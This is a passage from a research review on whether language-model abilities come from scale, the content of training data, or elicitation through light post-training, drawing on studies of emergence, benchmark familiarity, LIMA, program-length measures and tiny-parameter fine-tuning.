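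The evidence from real text is weaker. In Pythia, a family of open language models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most tokens it fell gradually across several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on many quanta, though they accept that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. The exponents also fit poorly, since under the theory β should equal α/(α + 1), which is 0.26 for the refitted α, but the refitted β is 0.37. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for the number of training steps and proposes that skills depend on one another, which would change the order in which a model learns them.

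### Skills in combination

Arora and Goyal study how a model comes to combine skills. They treat each piece of text as drawing on a random handful of skills, and define competence in a skill as the share of questions a model answers correctly on texts that need it. They show that when the error rate halves, the model becomes as competent with pairs of skills as it was with single skills.

The main step is to treat two texts joined together as one. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of texts, and scaling cuts this to 5%. At most 10% of the joined texts then contain a mistake, which matches the old error rate, but each joined text can count as a random collection of pairs of skills. The competence that the old error rate guaranteed on single skills therefore now extends to pairs. If each tenfold increase in scale halves the excess loss, a second one extends the same competence to sets of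 four skills.

With 10,000 skills there are about 400 trillion sets of four, far more than any training corpus could cover. A model that handles even a tenth of them must be using many combinations it never saw in training. This answers the objection that a language model can only repeat what is in its data. It also makes the data view more plausible, since new text could add many more abilities than appear in the text.

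However, this result depends on Arora and Goyal's assumptions that the scaling law holds, that texts mix skills at random, and that wrong answers closely track the excess loss. They also measure competence on questions about ordinary text, whereas many tasks require a model to produce a long solution. Qu found that small models sometimes fail at such tasks even when they have each of the skills required.

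### The dispute over emergent abilities

Both theories try to explain why particular abilities sometimes seem to appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply. GPT-3 models could barely add and subtract three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters. On a test of word meaning in context, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the design change they had suggested. Many of the model families in the survey were trained on the same amount of data at every size, so these cases are better evidence about the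 effects of size and compute than about those of added data.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. As the chance of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of a complete answer rises from 0.001 to 0.03 to 0.35. The model improves steadily, but its score seems to jump. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes how Schaeffer and colleagues made the jump in GPT models' arithmetic disappear by giving partial credit, and created apparent jumps in vision models by changing the score.

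In Li and Liu's terms, an ability of this kind was already in the smaller model's tail. With a 0.5 probability of getting each token right, the model would produce the complete answer about once in a thousand attempts, so enough sampling would have revealed the ability before it "emerged".

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six of their tasks, the loss improved in small models while accuracy stayed near chance. But they also saw jumps on classification tasks, which have no long answers to give partial credit for. Later researchers looked for jumps that still appear with a smoother score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to the right option in multiple-choice tests, which rose markedly only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*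 (2025) compared models that differed only in their random starting parameters. Even on a continuous measure of error, the models fell into two clusters, one that had learned the task and one that had not.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, with ten training runs at each size. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had started to repeat. Within a run, the probability of the right number stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model. The timing of this jump varied from run to run, though it came earlier on average in larger models, and some small models never showed it.

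Each jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects a prediction. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 components from just after the jump into the model from just before it, they recovered most of the gain. The earlier model evidently had nearly everything it needed, but it did not yet have the ability because it still had to learn those attention patterns through further training.

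*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). If they are right, some jumps in performance occur because larger models make better use of the prompt, and the skill being tested may not be new.

By late 2026, neither side's original position fully held up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers also see sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. It remains unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in how the model works internally. Much of the clearest evidence for real jumps also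 comes from small models and simple tasks, rather than from the abilities people usually have in mind when they discuss frontier AI.

### Weak and strong scaling hypotheses

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate two claims that are often called the scaling hypothesis. The weak version is that loss falls as a power law as compute grows. The strong version is that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that experiments could refute the weak version, for instance by showing that loss had stopped falling, but not the strong one, because its supporters do not say which abilities will appear or when.

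Their criticism applies more to the unpredictability than to the idea that scaling adds abilities. The claim would be testable if someone named an ability in advance and estimated when it would appear. Michaud and colleagues suggest doing this by estimating how often a skill would help predict the training text. Other researchers try to predict emergence by fine-tuning smaller models.

The evidence for the weak version is strong within the range researchers have tested, and it gives the data view limited support. Training a model of fixed size on more text lowers its loss, and repeating old text is not a lasting substitute for adding new text. The strong version needs evidence about particular abilities, which a formula for average loss cannot provide.

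The laws also leave out nearly everything the elicitation view is about. The "Okay" opening improved Olmo-3-7B's mathematics without changing N or D, so the formula gives the same loss for the model with and without it. When a new model outscores an old one, lower pretraining loss may explain some of the gain, but the loss alone cannot show how much came from better post-training or prompting.

In the formula, D is the number of training tokens, regardless of what they contain. A trillion tokens of advertising copy and a trillion tokens of worked proofs therefore give the same D. Researchers can fit separate constants for different collections of text, but to learn which abilities a collection adds, they have to change its contents and test the resulting models.

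## How the content of training data shapes abilities

Researchers at Apple ran this kind of test for *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). For each of ten benchmarks, they ranked web pages by similarity to a set of practice questions and kept the top tenth of the text. They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens of each selection.

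The table gives percentage scores on three of the benchmarks. MMLU questions are multiple-choice with four options. TriviaQA is a general-knowledge quiz without answer choices, and the task in HellaSwag is to identify the most sensible continuation of a short everyday scene.

| Web pages that resemble | MMLU | TriviaQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0 | 25.3 | 50.8 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
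| HellaSwag | 28.7 | 15.6 | 61.5 |
| All ten benchmarks | 48.9 | 40.4 | 59.9 |

On every benchmark, the model trained on matching pages came first or tied for first. The model trained on HellaSwag-like pages did little better on MMLU than guessing, which would score 25%. All the models had the same size, number of training tokens and compute, so the differences must come from what the pages contained. The researchers removed passages that overlapped with test questions, and even the highest-ranked pages resembled the practice questions only moderately.

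### Von Werra's argument from uneven data

People often call AI's abilities jagged because a model can excel at one task and fail at another that looks no harder. Von Werra argues in *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* that this unevenness reflects uneven training data. Early language models were good at recipes, gift ideas and news summaries, which are common on the web, but bad at programming and mathematics, partly because early training sets contained few good examples of either.

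Models then improved quickly at programming as developers made more use of public code. Von Werra counts 28 million public repositories, with more than a billion saved changes and 500 million accepted proposals for changes each year. These records include finished programs and show how programmers find and fix mistakes. The Qwen team gathered up to a trillion tokens of mathematical data, some of them synthetic. Data on scientific research was still lacking when von Werra wrote, because papers report results but seldom record the failed experiments and discussions that led to them. Synthetic data could not easily fill this gap, since checking a scientific claim often takes a physical experiment.

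Von Werra also points to distillation, training one model on text that another has written. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to teach its R1 model to reason at length, then taught much smaller models to do the same by fine-tuning them on R1's written reasoning. On this account, a new method may be the best way to produce an ability for the first time, but other models can then learn it from data.

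The history fits von Werra's argument, but it also fits other explanations. Programming has plentiful data, but it also has automatic tests and customers willing to pay. Inferring that data were good because a model did well also risks circular reasoning, so a fair test has to measure the data separately from the model's performance. The argument would be weaker if models did well where relevant data were scarce, failed at things their data covered thoroughly, or improved at a task after training on something unrelated.

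Von Werra also makes a stronger claim, that models show "no notable signs of generalization" beyond the tasks in their training. The Apple experiments give some reason to doubt this. The researchers also selected pages that resembled 39 other benchmarks, none of which overlapped with the original ten. After training on 1.4 trillion tokens, a model given these pages averaged 65.0% on the original ten, compared with 63.3% for one trained on unfiltered text and 64.8% for one trained on the output of a leading general-purpose filter. Selecting for up to five of the other benchmarks did not steadily improve scores on the original ten, but selecting for more did. The gain is small, and the two sets of benchmarks test broadly similar abilities, so this is evidence of modest transfer between related tasks.

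### Common and rare concepts

Counting how often something appears in the training data gives an independent measure of coverage. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) did this for models that work with both images and text. They listed 4,029 concepts, including objects, animals and activities, from 27 tests, and counted the training examples in which each concept appeared in both the image and its caption. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models, some of which matched images to text and others generated images.

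Performance on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of its frequency in the training data. Going from 100 examples to 1,000 improved performance as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, although the second step takes ten times as many new examples. More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the training sets.

Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models score higher on common concepts only because the training data contains more near-copies of the test images for those concepts. They examined models trained on a set of 200 million examples from which the 50 million most similar to the tests had been removed. Scores fell, but models still scored higher on more common concepts. The same relationship held for models trained on 30 million artificial images and captions with a very different mix of concepts, which makes it less likely that common things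 on the web just happen to be easy to recognise.

They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as wormsnakes and eggnog. Models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for the most capable models. How often a concept appears in the training data therefore strongly predicts performance, but a better model can learn more from a few examples.

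More recent work on language models supports the link with frequency but also complicates it. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) shows that models learn common tokens early in training and rare ones much later, as the theory of quanta predicts. However, *LongTail-Swap* (2025) compares models of the same size trained on 10 million and 100 million words, and finds that those trained on the larger collection handled rare words better than the others handled words that had appeared equally often in the smaller one. The rest of the text evidently helps a model learn from the few examples it gets, so counting examples of a task will underestimate what a model can learn about it.

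### Facts that a model stores but cannot retrieve

A model can also fail to use a fact that appeared in its training data hundreds of times. In a 2023 part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small language models on the biographies until the models could reproduce them almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, and asked the same kinds of question about the other half.

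The models answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. They got a third of the birth date questions right, where the date always came straight after the person's name in the biography, but did poorly on most of the rest. A larger model trained on each biography 1,350 times also failed. When Allen-Zhu and Li wrote five biographies of each person, with the same facts in different words and a different order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Even putting the same six sentences into five random orders, without rewording them, raised accuracy to 70%.

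To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to read facts from a model's internal activity as it processed a biography. When the model had been trained on a single biography per person, a classifier could not identify the employer until the model reached the words just before it. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding text, roughly as "the person born on this date who went to this university works here". When the model had been trained on varied biographies, the classifiers could identify all six facts before the text had stated any of them. The model had linked each fact to the person's name, which is the information given in a question.

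Varied text about some people also helped the model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added biographies of another 100,000 people, five for each person, to the pretraining data and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. Including questions and answers about half of the people in pretraining, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, also produced high accuracy on the other half, at 86.6%.

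These results are hard to reconcile with a simple version of either the data view or the elicitation view. Only the rewritten biographies gave the model usable knowledge, although the data view implies that one biography and five rewritten ones are equivalent because they contain the same facts. Fine-tuning could not make up for the way the model had stored the facts, whereas the elicitation view implies that it should bring out stored facts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, by contrast, extra attempts or reinforcement learning did bring out facts that models rarely produced.

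Whether the ability was "already present" depends on the task. The model could easily recite the biography but could not answer a question about it, even after fine-tuning. However, the questions called for an immediate answer. A model that wrote out the biography first might be able to find the answer in its own text, so a longer response might elicit an ability that fine-tuning did not.

Storage capacity is unlikely to be the obstacle. A 2024 paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series estimates that models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, so a seven-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Well-known facts also appear on the web in many wordings, so the problem should mainly affect facts that appear in only one or two places. Allen-Zhu and Li recommended having a language model rewrite such material before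 pretraining, and developers have since adopted rewriting on a large scale. Nemotron-CC, one of the collections in the Apple experiments, has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic text made by language models rephrasing web pages. Its developers had the best pages rewritten in five styles.

### Documents that teach procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, investigated what models use to solve mathematical problems when they aren't repeating an answer they have read. The most direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, train the model again and see how the probability of an answer changes. Doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation, so Ruis and colleagues used an approximation called an influence function. They applied it to two Cohere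 models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model.

The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions put to the smaller model and 30% of those put to the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. The sample did contain answers to many steps of the arithmetic problems, but the documents containing them were not especially influential.

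The influential documents tended to show a method. Twenty of the questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. For all 20, the 100 documents that most influenced the larger model included some that explained how to calculate a slope, in mathematical notation or computer code. The same documents also tended to influence many slope questions, even when the numbers differed. One page about slopes can therefore help with many slope problems, a form of generalisation that counting matching answers would miss.

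The study's main weakness is that Ruis and colleagues examined only 2.5 billion tokens, a small sample of the pretraining data. The sample could have missed the documents that mattered most for mathematics if those were very rare. The researchers consider this unlikely because the documents they found were clearly relevant and the problems were very simple. Influence also carried over only between problems of the same type, so a document that helped with slopes did not generally help with arithmetic. The study therefore does not show that models learn a general reasoning skill from such documents.

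Later researchers tested the value of procedures more directly by training models on sequences generated by simple algorithms, which contain no facts about the world and hardly resemble ordinary language. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that different kinds of sequence strengthened different algorithmic skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that briefly training models on such sequences before normal pretraining helped them learn from language, code and mathematics. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models do not generalise, because the sequences contained no examples of the later tasks. It still supports the broader view that the content of training data shapes abilities, since a change in the data improved later learning.

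### Practising for the test

Some abilities that data seem to add may be little more than familiarity with a test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied what happens when developers train models on the kind of task a benchmark uses. This differs from leaking the test questions into the training data, and they do not consider it cheating. Several developers now include questions and instructions in pretraining, and others choose their mix of pretraining text partly by its effect on benchmark scores.

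"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compares 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. After that, the newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark.

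The evidence suggests that newer models lead on MMLU mainly because they are better at choosing a lettered answer, not necessarily because they know more. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed the lettered options and instead measured the probability each model assigned to each answer, the newer models' lead disappeared without any extra training. On two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and a set of school science questions called ARC, newer models had no lead in the usual format but gained one when the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice.

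The same doubt applies to the MMLU scores in the Apple experiments. A model trained on HellaSwag-like pages may have scored close to chance because it could not handle lettered answer options. Its low TriviaQA score is harder to explain this way, since that test is not multiple choice.

Practice also lowered the amount of compute at which abilities seemed to emerge. Older models began to beat chance on MMLU at about 10²² operations of pretraining compute, roughly the amount used for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After practice on 64,000 examples, the threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly the amount used for a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. Smaller models evidently had some of the relevant knowledge already, but the test could not detect it before the practice.

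The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because the practice set contained about 200 million tokens of worked mathematics, enough to teach a model some mathematics as well as the style of the test. Old and new models performed about equally well after the practice, so it could replace whatever the newer models had gained from their training, but that gain could have been either skill or familiarity with the test. The comparison also holds pretraining compute equal. Many newer models had far more compute, so the result does not imply that newer models in general are no better than older ones.

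Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, reduced this problem by letting models practise on each benchmark, starting with only one solved example. The model attempted the benchmark's questions many times, and reinforcement learning rewarded the answer it gave most often to each question. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning beat their base model by an average of 27 percentage points, but the gap nearly vanished after all the models had the same practice. Memorising the questions does not explain this, because models did almost as well on questions kept out of the practice.

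Such a large gain from one solved example suggests that the base model already had most of the ability. But the model may have gained more than "familiarity", because rewarding a model's most common answer also makes its correct reasoning more consistent, which goes beyond learning the format of a test. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was an exception, and kept its lead after every model had practised. Wang and Heckel suggest that training on a much stronger model's reasoning improved its underlying ability, which fits von Werra's account of distillation.

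Whether further training adds an ability depends on what the training data contains that the model lacked. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) matched the gains from light fine-tuning on 17 tasks by adding one adjustment to each layer of a model and keeping it the same for every question. For a made-up cipher or lookup table, however, the model had to learn the rule from the new data.

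## Drawing out abilities with very little training

When very little training produces a large gain, the model must already have had most of the ability. For example, 26 bytes can store a phrase of 26 letters, but not the meanings of English words, the rules of arithmetic and a method for solving word problems. If adding 26 bytes to a model makes it much better at word problems, nearly all of that knowledge must already have been in the model. Adding 26 bytes could not teach a model a table of 1,000 random ten-digit numbers, because the table takes about four kilobytes to store however capable the model is.

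*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains how a single example can have such a large effect. A model might reasonably answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One worked example is enough to show which kind of answer the user wants, and the model can then answer thousands of similar questions because it could already add. Choosing among 1,000 procedures that a model already knows takes only about ten bits of information.

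### From LIMA to the elicitation theory

*LIMA* (2023), short for "Less Is More for Alignment", made this idea well known. The team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and responses, some taken from question-and-answer forums and some written by the team. The prompts varied widely, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. The paper proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which says that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, compares the model to a student who doesn't realise they know an answer until they see a few good examples.

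In the elicitation theory of post-training, Lambert also attributes most of a model's performance to pretraining, but rejects the word "superficial". Writing in Interconnects, Lambert compares a base model to the chassis and engine of a Formula 1 car. A team keeps much the same chassis and engine all season but can make the car much faster by improving its aerodynamics. Lambert's team raised the average score of an open model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 while leaving its pretraining mostly unchanged.

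Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model's style and its scores on chat tests, but notes that these gains often don't carry over to harder tasks. The main evidence for the theory comes from reinforcement learning. Developers had fine-tuned models on as many as 14 million worked mathematics examples, and reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems then produced much better results. That would be surprising if post-training had to teach the mathematics from scratch.

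However, Lambert counts mid-training as part of post-training, and mid-training can add a lot of new material. Lambert also agrees that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is often safer to assume that pretraining covered a skill, because it is so hard to tell whether it did. That may be a sensible working assumption, but it isn't evidence that pretraining covered the skill.

### Measuring a task by the length of a program

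Neither LIMA nor Lambert says exactly what counts as a capability or how little training counts as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition based on the length of computer programs. A task T is a collection of inputs, with a probability for each and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is

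C(T, δ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T.

If the program can use a model θ without counting the model's size, the complexity becomes

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T with the help of θ.

The information a model contains about a task is the difference in length between the program needed without the model and the program needed with it. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a long program on their own but only a short one with a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score against program length rather than setting a cutoff for "short".

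No procedure can find the shortest program for every task, so researchers can only build programs that work and treat their lengths as upper limits on the shortest length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds of program. The first puts instructions or examples in the prompt, the second contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before using it, and the third contains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. The length includes the Python script and its data or adapter, but not standard software libraries. The programs use the model to compress text, so text that the model predicts well takes up little space.

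The researchers tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that software can check, such as "use only lowercase". Without adaptation, none of the pretrained models solved more than 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A 545-byte program raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%, and a 151-kilobyte one raised it to 78.4%. A 499-byte program raised Olmo3 7B's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. On IFEval, the models reached their best scores with programs of just over 1.25 megabytes.

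Even these sizes may overstate how much the model needed. The script for a prompting program takes up 463 bytes by itself, so if the 545-byte program was a prompting program, only about 82 bytes concerned the task. For comparison, Olmo3 7B's pretraining text was about 24 terabytes.

### How pretraining and post-training change the length

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared versions of the same model from different stages of training. When Olmo3 7B had random parameters, no program they tried got it above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining it could reach 67.6%, but this took a program of about 625 kilobytes. Its best IFEval score took a program of about 3.1 megabytes, and SmolLM3's best GSM8K score took one of 6.2 gigabytes.

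After post-training, lengthening programs beyond about 1.25 kilobytes hardly improved the scores. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible, though often only with a long program, and that post-training cuts the required length to less than a kilobyte. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%.

The 6.2-gigabyte figure is probably far too high. It is about the size of the whole model, which suggests the program replaced every parameter. But the new parameters came from fine-tuning on a dataset that compresses to about four megabytes. A program that contained the dataset and repeated the fine-tuning could in principle get the same score while being less than a thousandth as long.

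It is also unclear whether post-training drew out the mathematics or taught it. A model that learned school mathematics entirely in post-training would also need only a short program afterwards. Both models' post-training data included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept could explain part of the change. Between pretraining and post-training, the models also had mid-training, on 3.2 trillion tokens for SmolLM3 and 150 billion for Olmo3 7B. The more convincing evidence for elicitation is therefore how much a few hundred bytes can improve a model that has had only pretraining.

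### Training thirteen parameters

Another approach is to limit how many parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closes 95% of it. The pattern held across several types of task and several model families.

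Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reached similarly small numbers with reinforcement learning. A language model processes text by multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices of weights. LoRA, a common method of cheap fine-tuning, leaves each matrix W alone and adds the product of two much smaller ones. For Qwen2.5-7B this still means training at least 2.5 million numbers, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026). Morris and colleagues' version, TinyLoRA, changes the matrix to

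W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from W itself and capture the directions in which W has its strongest effects. The P matrices are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vₙ, which set the strength of a few changes whose directions are fixed in advance. All the matrices in the model can share these numbers.

Training just 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues give its score before training as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another, so the gain could be 15 points or only about three. Their results on harder material are more informative. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%. Training 13 parameters gave about two-thirds of the full gain, and training 196 gave 87%. The scores before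 training and after full training come from an earlier study, so differences in testing may account for some of the gaps between scores.

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning at this size, reaching only 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because the two methods require a model to absorb different amounts of information. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. Their GSM8K training went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts each time, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits in total, or about 11 kilobytes. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every token of a written solution, including wording irrelevant to the answer, and 13 parameters cannot store all of that.

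The results depend heavily on the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through post-training, so its results are weak evidence of what pretraining alone supplied. With Qwen2.5-7B-Math, training 196 parameters gave only 29% of the full gain, and training 392 gave 70%. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Larger Qwen models also needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones to come close to their best scores.

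### A few examples from a stronger model

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* used far fewer examples than the 1,000 in *LIMA*. Fine-tuning on 29 traces, or written records of reasoning, from DeepSeek-R1 gave the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct much stronger reasoning. The versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters improved little or got worse, even though they became better at predicting traces they had not seen. They had apparently learned to imitate R1's writing without becoming better at solving problems.

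To check whether the larger model gained more simply because it had more parameters to train, the researchers trained only a tiny adapter on the 32-billion-parameter model. The model still improved substantially. They suggest that general reasoning is already partly present in large models, which would mean that scaling adds the ability and a little training draws it out.

However, the 7-billion-parameter result does not prove that the smaller model lacked the ability. Morris and colleagues greatly improved a model of the same size and family by training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning. Wang and Heckel got large gains from another 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with one solved example followed by reinforcement learning. Copying long traces from R1 may be a poor way to draw reasoning out of a small model.

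Traces from a stronger model also carry information of their own. Li and Liu point out that good demonstrations can pass on behaviour that a model would not have produced by itself. If each of the 29 traces has 5,000 tokens and the model needs one bit per token to encode them, the traces would contain about 18 kilobytes, or about 700 times as much as the 26-byte update. That is too little to teach a course in mathematics, but plenty to show a model how to check its work or abandon a failing approach.

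*The Valley of Code Reasoning* (2025) gives some support to this view of what traces contain. When researchers fine-tuned models on programming traces, it made no difference whether the solutions were correct. The models must have been learning something other than right answers, most likely a way of working through problems. The experiment cannot show whether that way of working was new to them.

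A small number of training problems can still provide a lot of information. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained adapters to copy the predictions of models that had been through reinforcement learning. The adapters were trained on only 100 problems and had less than 0.5% as many parameters as the base model, yet they matched the reinforcement-trained models on GSM8K and MATH-500. But they learned from the stronger model's full set of probabilities at each token, which contain far more information than 100 answers. The result shows that a small update can capture what reinforcement learning changed, but not that 100 problems would have been enough to discover those changes without a trained model to copy.

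Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for signs of new abilities inside models. They compared which attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) were active on reasoning problems before and after training. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces activated many more heads, most of which stayed active. Reinforcement learning activated only a few, and this set kept changing during training. This suggests that learning from traces does more than change a model's style.

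Tests of whether the new heads mattered gave mixed results. Switching off several of them in a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its AIME 2025 score from 26.6% to 16.6%, a drop of three problems out of 30. In a 7-billion-parameter model, switching off the new heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40% to 53.3%. The heads already existed in the base model, so training may have given old components a new use.

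### Gains that keep growing with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that post-training keeps improving scores after the first few examples, which should not happen if it only teaches a format. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-step questions. Scores rose roughly as a power of the number of examples, although this pattern must eventually break down because no score can exceed 100%.

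They also trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24%. Much of the early evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis came from comparisons of this sort, in which a pleasant chat style can evidently win over correct mathematics.

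Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the models' mistakes and found that about 100 examples fixed most formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added more examples. This is strong evidence against the claim that post-training teaches only style, but weaker evidence that it creates new abilities, since the extra examples could instead make the model more reliable at reasoning that the base model sometimes gets right. Researchers would need to sample the base model many times to tell these two explanations apart.

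Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis never required a few examples to bring a model to its highest possible score. Their definition includes a target score because a short program may be enough to reach 70%, while reaching 95% may take a much longer one. Including a target makes the hypothesis easier to test but also weaker, because the last part of the gain may still require teaching.

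New facts are a clearer case of teaching. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's knowledge ended. They then asked questions that combined each event with an older fact, such as the name of the father of the artist who had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. Fine-tuning on the events raised the score from 12% to 37% for the base model, and from 27% to 55% for a version that had first practised multi-step questions without any later news. The practice helped the model use facts that it had to learn from the new data.

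### Measuring how much a model learns

Donoway and colleagues propose a way to tell elicitation from teaching by measuring how much a model takes in as it trains. For each training example, they record the model's loss before it learns from that example, then subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum is the excess description length:

EDL = sum over training examples of (loss on first seeing the example − final test loss).

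Suppose a model's loss starts at three bits per answer and ends at one, and we add up the loss above that final level across the training examples. If the first example brings the loss down to one, the total is two bits. If the loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples, the total is about 1,000 bits. Both cases start and end at the same loss, but the first looks like elicitation and the second like teaching. When the training answers are random, the total averages zero, because nothing the model memorises helps with new questions.

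*Bits That Count* applies this measure to arithmetic, science questions, reading comprehension and other tasks. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example often brought out much of its best performance. Teaching a new ability to a similar level took orders of magnitude more information. Controlled experiments on models' prior knowledge showed that this knowledge caused the difference.

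Donoway and colleagues point out a weakness in this measure. A model usually learns the format of an answer before it learns how to get the answer right, so early training can look like elicitation even when the ability comes later. They recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself. Raghavendra and colleagues also found, from their error counts, that formatting improved first and reasoning improved more slowly.

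### What the length of a program leaves out

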